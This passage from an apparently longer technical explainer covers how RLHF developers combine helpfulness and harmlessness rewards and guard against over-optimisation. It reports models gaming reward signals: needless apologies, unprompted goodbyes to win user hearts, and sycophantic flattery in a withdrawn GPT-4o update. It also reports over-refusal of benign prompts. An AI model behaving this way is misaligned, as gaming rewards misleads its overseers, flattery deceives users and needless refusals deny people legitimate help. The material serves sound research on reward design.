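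Multiplication needs scores with a meaningful zero. With ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, an answer scoring −2 and −3 would get a reward of 6. Multiplication doesn't need matching scales, though, because doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. With a weighted sum, adding the same amount to every score on one criterion leaves the ranking unchanged, but multiplying those scores by a constant can change it.

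The table also shows the complete instructions beating the flat refusal, 0.19 to 0.10, although most people would probably prefer the refusal. This happens whenever the harmlessness evaluator scores a serious violation as borderline and the refusal is curt enough. A catastrophic answer and a harmless but useless one both get 0, so the reward doesn't train the policy to choose the useless one.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and one with the new approach. A language model judged their answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The new approach produced fewer harmful answers to ambiguous requests and about as many to plainly innocent or malicious ones. Its harmless answers to malicious requests scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. That scale gives a flat refusal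 1 and concrete, safe alternatives 3, so it rewards much the same behaviour as the training did.

The human results are more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. The next table shows how they judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often they found each model's answer the more helpful of the two, and the remaining cases were ties.

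| Model | Judged harmless | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| New approach | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Even there, we can't attribute all of the improvement to multiplying the scores, because the new approach also included example answers with partial help and a reward for helpful refusals, both of which could work with a different formula. The experiment supports the approach as a whole, so a developer who already has separate scores would still have to test whether multiplying them works better than adding them.

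### Limiting the average harm

The rules so far fix the trade-off before training starts. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm and let training find the weight that meets it. Ideally, no answer would have a cost above 0, the border between harmless and harmful. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so the team limited the average instead:

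maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost and d is a safety margin. The team set d to 0 in the first of three rounds and to 3 in the other two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

Training turns the limit into a weight called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy is trained on

reward = (R − λ · C) / (1 + λ)

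and λ changes as training goes on:

log λ(new) = log λ + α · λ · (average of C + d)

where α sets the speed of the change. In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost were −1, the limit would be broken by 2 points and λ would rise to about 1.08. If the average cost were −5, the policy would be well within the limit and λ would fall to about 0.92. A small change at each step adds up over hundreds of steps.

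Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of 2, and a harmless one has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −2. When λ is 0.1, the harmful answer's combined score is 2.55 and the harmless one's is 1.09. When λ is 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The harmless answer scores higher once λ passes 0.5, which will eventually happen if the policy keeps breaking the cost limit, because λ rises while it does.

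To test whether the changing weight helps, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with R − ν · C and seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest values improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. The policies trained with values of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the one trained with the changing weight.

This doesn't prove that a fixed weight is always worse. If λ settles at some value, a developer could use that value from the start, and the team tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5. But a changing weight is more practical, because one training run finds a suitable value, while a search takes seven. It can also penalize harm heavily early on, when the policy is harmful, and less heavily later, so that the policy doesn't become needlessly cautious.

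Over the three rounds, the share of answers to a set of difficult prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers, and these comparisons were used to calculate Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess. The final model's rating was 364 points higher than the starting model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the starting model, respectively. The constraint can't be responsible for all of this improvement, because later rounds also added new annotations and harder prompts. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, also had little training in avoiding harm, so it had plenty of room to improve.

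The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. The margin d makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The average also depends on the prompts. Adding thousands of questions about gardening would lower the average cost without making any dangerous answer safer, and λ would fall. A developer can reduce both problems by setting a separate limit for each kind of prompt, or by limiting the share of answers with a positive cost. A filter like LaMDA's could then remove some of the individual answers that a limit on the average would allow.

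### When training rescales the rewards

The training algorithm may change the effect of even a carefully chosen weight. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer.

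Developers usually combine several rewards by adding them and then normalising the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning digital music into programs, points out that the reward that varies most can then dominate, regardless of the weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding them. The table shows how this changes the result for four invented answers when the rewards are weighted equally.

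| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | −1.18 | −0.18 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | −0.32 | 0.35 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.35 |
| D | 8 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.18 |

The usual method gives the most harmful answer the largest boost because helpfulness scores vary much more than harmlessness scores. If each reward is normalised first, answer B ranks highest.

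Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, were more concerned with a second problem, that normalising the combined reward can erase differences between answers. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, so it gets no more credit for earning both than for earning one. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), calls this reward collapse. Normalising each reward separately gives the answer that earns both an advantage of 1.41. A further step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

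Separate normalisation doesn't recover every difference. In one of the paper's examples, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. According to the paper, its method gives them non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. This cancellation is arguably correct, since each answer meets one criterion and equal weights mean the criteria matter equally.

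The method can also magnify trivial differences. If four answers to a recipe question have harmlessness scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, normalising turns the gap of 0.01 into a gap of about 1.7, the same as if the scores had been 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Harmlessness then influences the policy as strongly as helpfulness, even though all four answers are harmless. A developer might set a minimum for the standard deviation so that differences smaller than the evaluator's usual error have little effect.

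In the NVIDIA experiments, separate normalisation usually did better than GRPO. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools with an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. Some developers instead skip dividing by the standard deviation, which also preserves more differences between answers. In the same test, a model trained this way never learned the format.

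The experiments also show that changing a criterion's weight may have little effect. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model first learned to keep its answers short, which is much easier than getting them right. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

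Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. Smaller weights on this reward then led steadily to more long answers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, separate normalisation reached 57.7% accuracy with this condition and 53.1% without it, but the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Programs calculated all of these rewards, so they had none of the errors of learned evaluators. The finding about difficulty probably carries over to learned evaluators, because a flat refusal is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, just as a short answer is an easy way to score well on length. A developer could give credit for harmlessness only to answers that reach a minimum helpfulness. But this would be dangerous unless the helpfulness evaluator gives credit for a good refusal, as OpenAI's does, because the policy would otherwise get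 no credit for refusing to help a poisoner.

### Who sets the weights

Every rule depends on numbers that somebody chose. LaMDA uses a threshold and a factor of 3, Llama 2 uses a cut-off of 0.15, and *Safe RLHF* uses a margin. When scores are multiplied, the choice lies in how the evaluators assign them. Someone at OpenAI had to decide which violations are severe enough for a score of 0, and scoring a borderline answer 0.8 instead of 0.4 doubles its reward.

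In these projects, the developers made such choices themselves, mostly by trying several values and looking at the results. They are well placed to see how a number affects the policy, but they have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable. People outside the company, such as regulators and users, could debate a limit like "no more than one answer in a thousand may be harmful" more easily than a weight like "λ = 1.08". The limit in *Safe RLHF* would be harder for them to debate, because a cost of −3 has no obvious meaning outside the cost model.

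The alternative is to learn the weights from overall judgements. Annotators compare pairs of answers and say which is better all things considered, and the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the differences in criterion scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁ · difference in helpfulness + w₂ · difference in harmlessness)

Suppose that when two answers are equally harmless, annotators choose the one that is 1 point more helpful 73% of the time. Then w₁ is 1. If they also choose an answer that is 1 point more harmless but 1 point less helpful 73% of the time, then w₂ − w₁ is 1, so w₂ is 2. With only two numbers to learn, a few hundred comparisons may be enough. ArmoRM's gate learns similarly from preferences but sets different weights for each prompt, which takes far more data. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also used fitted weights, but researchers wrote the rankings that the weights had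 to match.

Learned weights describe how annotators chose, which may differ from how much they value each criterion. In Hosking's experiment, refusals lowered overall ratings much more than factual errors did, so weights fitted to those ratings would train a policy to give accuracy little priority. Evaluator errors can also distort the weights. Noisy correctness scores predict overall choices poorly, so correctness gets a low weight even when annotators care about it a great deal.

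The weights can also be impossible to determine from the data. When correctness and helpfulness grades rise and fall together, as they do in HelpSteer2, a large weight on one predicts the choices about as well as a large weight on the other. The developer needs pairs in which the criteria favour different answers. These are rare in ordinary data, so the developer may have to write some.

Annotators can agree on every grade and still disagree about the trade-off, like the two groups in the earlier example. A single weight fitted to all of them is then a compromise that may suit nobody. Fitting a separate weight for each annotator would reveal the disagreement, but not which group's weight should be used.

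Weights fitted to annotators' choices are a useful check on weights chosen by a developer. If a developer weights harmlessness three times as heavily as helpfulness but the annotators' choices imply equal weights, someone should be able to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as harm that annotators can't see from a single answer.

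## What happens when a model is trained against the evaluators

Training a policy changes the answers that its evaluators have to score. An evaluator that ranks ordinary answers well may badly misjudge the trained policy's answers, and training favours the answers that the evaluator overrates. If training continues long enough, the evaluator's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

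### From a useful score to a misleading one

At the start, the policy writes answers like those the annotators judged, so the scores are fairly reliable and the answers improve. As training continues, the policy writes more answers of kinds that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator scores some of these too low and others too high. Training makes the underrated answers rarer and the overrated ones more common, so the errors don't cancel out. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies highly, so a policy trained on that score can raise it by adding needless apologies.

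Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as they are optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then trained policies on a proxy's score, or used it for best-of-n selection, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

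Two formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. When d is 4, the score returns to 0, the original model's level. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

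Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

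Random errors in the evaluator can't explain the fall in quality on their own. If the errors vary as much as real quality does, about half of any gain in the score is real, so quality still rises. Quality falls only if the policy reaches answers where a pattern the evaluator learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but beyond some length they only waste the reader's time.

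*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the quality of these policies, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

However, a gold model can't reveal every kind of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the difference between the labels and what people actually want.

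### A weak evaluator among several

When a developer adds up scores for several criteria, the least accurate evaluator can do the most damage. Suppose real helpfulness and real harmlessness each have a standard deviation of 1, and the helpfulness evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. These qualities and both evaluators' errors are all independent and normally distributed. The developer picks an answer whose total score is two standard deviations above average, which is about what the best of 30 answers would reach. The table shows the average result with an accurate harmlessness evaluator and with a weak one.

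| Harmlessness evaluator (invented data) | Gain in total score | Real gain in helpfulness | Real gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (errors of 0.5) | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Weak (errors of 2) | 5.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weak, with half the weight | 3.16 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

The weak evaluator produces the largest gain in total score but the smallest combined real gain. The choice of answer now depends mostly on the weak evaluator's errors, so helpfulness also improves less, even though the helpfulness evaluator hasn't changed. Halving the weak evaluator's weight restores the helpfulness gain but makes the answers somewhat less harmless. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged a preference evaluator with a weak rating model.

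The example assumes random errors. Policy training can do more harm, because the policy can keep moving towards whatever kind of answer the weak evaluator overrates.

### How one criterion affects the limit for another

Each evaluator may also stop being reliable at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One evaluator, METEOR, compares the reply's wording with a reference reply. The other is a classifier that checks whether the reply has the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The researchers measured quality by averaging several other automatic scores for wording and variety.

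The researchers first trained policies on one score at a time. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, giving a turning point for each score. They then used data from all these runs to estimate quality for different combinations of the two scores. The best combination differed from the pair of separate turning points. Because the two scores are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so a policy can pass the useful limit on a score that it is barely being trained to raise.

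The team's best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing each score to a target. A score's weight rises while the score is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then lowers the score. *Safe RLHF* also adjusts a multiplier during training, but it does so to limit harm, whereas these targets also limit scores that the developer wants to raise.

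This method produced better final quality than fixed weights chosen after ten trial runs, and it stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets from the combined estimate worked better than targets set at the separate turning points, and raising or lowering the combined-estimate targets by 10% made the results worse. Targets that were too low stopped improvement early, while targets that were too high allowed over-optimisation.

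The experiment is small, and neither score was learned from human preferences. Finding the targets also requires a trusted measure of quality, which developers usually lack. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to a learned reward model, but it also uses a gold model to find the turning point. A developer who can afford some human ratings should therefore collect them while training on all the criteria together, because a limit found for one evaluator alone may be wrong for the combination.

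### Refusal as an easy way to score well

A policy can score well on harmlessness by refusing, as Anthropic's early assistant showed. It may then refuse a request just because it contains words that often appear in dangerous ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which can sound threatening but are ordinary terms in database programming.

Over-refusal can also occur without a reward model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports it in models trained to imitate safe replies to toxic prompts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted more than 90% of attempts to make them misbehave after this training, but their refusal rates on prompts that only looked toxic rose above 20%. The refusals began early in training, and in a smaller model the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% before training ended.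 Replacing a learned harmlessness score with example answers therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal if nearly all the examples are refusals.

Adding a helpfulness reward doesn't necessarily prevent over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts and two rewards on harmful prompts, one for the model's reasoning and one for the harmlessness of its final answer. The harmlessness of the final answers soon plateaued, but the reasoning reward could still rise, and it dominated training from then on. This made answers to harmless prompts less helpful and increased over-refusal. Both kinds of prompt shared one limit on KL divergence, so changes that raised the reasoning reward left less room to improve helpfulness.

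*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines needless refusals and harmful compliance together, which would reveal such a side effect. In the experiment with competing rewards, stopping training when harmlessness leveled off would have limited the damage, although helpfulness might not have peaked by then.

### Meta's model of users' reactions

Meta tried adding a third reward model that predicts whether users will like an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training this 8-billion-parameter model to predict the probability that a user of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, will attach a heart to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of a million examples.

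The reward model seemed accurate. The team used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often users gave hearts. Hearts also had some connection with longer-term satisfaction, since new users who gave them more often were more likely to be active in their second week.

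However, the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped. The team left this bias in place and relied on the harmlessness reward model to counter it.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. The reward weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. The next table shows the results, including those from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version.

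| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. At the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 extra hearts, so the improvement could be very small. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have written many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

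Harmlessness scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim that training maintained helpfulness and harmlessness. They consider the lower weight a better balance.

At the higher weight, the model learned to end conversations unnecessarily. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

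The lower weight didn't lead to repeated goodbyes, but it nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye". At this weight, the model answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The lower weight therefore seems to have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

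Giving this evaluator a higher weight did bring more hearts, so unlike Gao's proxies, it still predicted the direction of its target. But hearts don't measure how useful a reply is, and a live test that counted only hearts would have favoured the worst version. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, which should discourage misplaced goodbyes, but they haven't tested this.

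### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model with a related fault in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

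The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse.

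An extra reward can have this effect even if the primary one stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 3 points less on user feedback. The honest answer leads by 0.7 if user feedback has a weight of 0.1, but trails by 0.2 if the weight is 0.4. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

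OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The user test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

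### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the evaluators, as Llama 2's developers did every week. The new labels then cover the answers that the old evaluators overrated.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model again took the place of people and judged answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. Heavy training pushed the gold score below 0 after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved equally far from the original model.

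Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old labels still contain information about which ordinary answers are good, which the newest labels alone may lack. Restarting the policy from the original model each round also gave the best results. A policy continued from the previous round sometimes failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

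Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains, using a formula in which the benefit of k rounds grows with log k. By that formula, the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The agreement is rough because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy.

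A developer using several criteria has to refresh the labels for each one. This becomes harder for harmlessness as the policy improves, since ordinary prompts produce few harmful answers to learn from. New labels also repeat any bias that people still have, so if users keep giving heart reactions to goodbyes, collecting more of them will strengthen the pattern.

### Several evaluators of one criterion

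A developer can also train several evaluators on the same criterion and combine their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one evaluator's mistake. Taking the minimum is more cautious, because an answer then needs a good score from every evaluator. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The table shows three invented answers, with the variance multiplied by 0.5.

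| Answer | Three harmlessness scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one evaluator | 3.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Overrated by all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The minimum and the variance penalty both reject the answer that only one evaluator overrates, while the average accepts it. None of the three rules detects an error that all the evaluators share. The scores also need a common zero and scale, or one evaluator could give the lowest score almost every time because its scores are generally lower.

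In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the average, the minimum and a variance penalty as ways to combine five reward models, and scored the results with a gold model. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, combining the models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation with either set of labels, but the average did with the noisy labels.

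Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

The five models had learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples, so they probably shared many errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that evaluators work better together when they also differ in their pretraining. Even then, policies learned to produce answers that every evaluator overrated.

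Wolf and colleagues also averaged the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per model, the average was no better than the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, both the average and the minimum improved and nearly matched the results of pooling all the labels. Several poor evaluators may therefore be less useful than one trained on more data.

Running five evaluators for each of several criteria also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including one shared network with several heads. But the more the evaluators share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

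### An evaluator the policy never trains on

Developers can hold back an evaluator and use it only to check the policy. If the training score rises while the held-back score falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the training evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training against one reward model may fail to improve the score from another, even when both learned from the same data. Each criterion needs its own check, because a rise in helpfulness can hide a fall in harmlessness if the developer looks only at the total score.

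Average scores can also hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. In Wolf's experiment, the average scores from the proxy and gold models grew closer from round to round, but the score distributions still moved apart late in training. People should therefore read a sample of the answers with the highest training scores.

A held-back evaluator, like a group of evaluators, may overrate the same confident or flattering answers if it learned from the same annotators. It also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between policies, since the chosen policy may be the one that benefits most from its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends new human judgements and adversarial prompts as well as checks on the scores.

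Those checks still depend on someone thinking of what to test for. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after withdrawing its update, but the first warning had come from testers who talked to the model. OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a release even when the test results look good.
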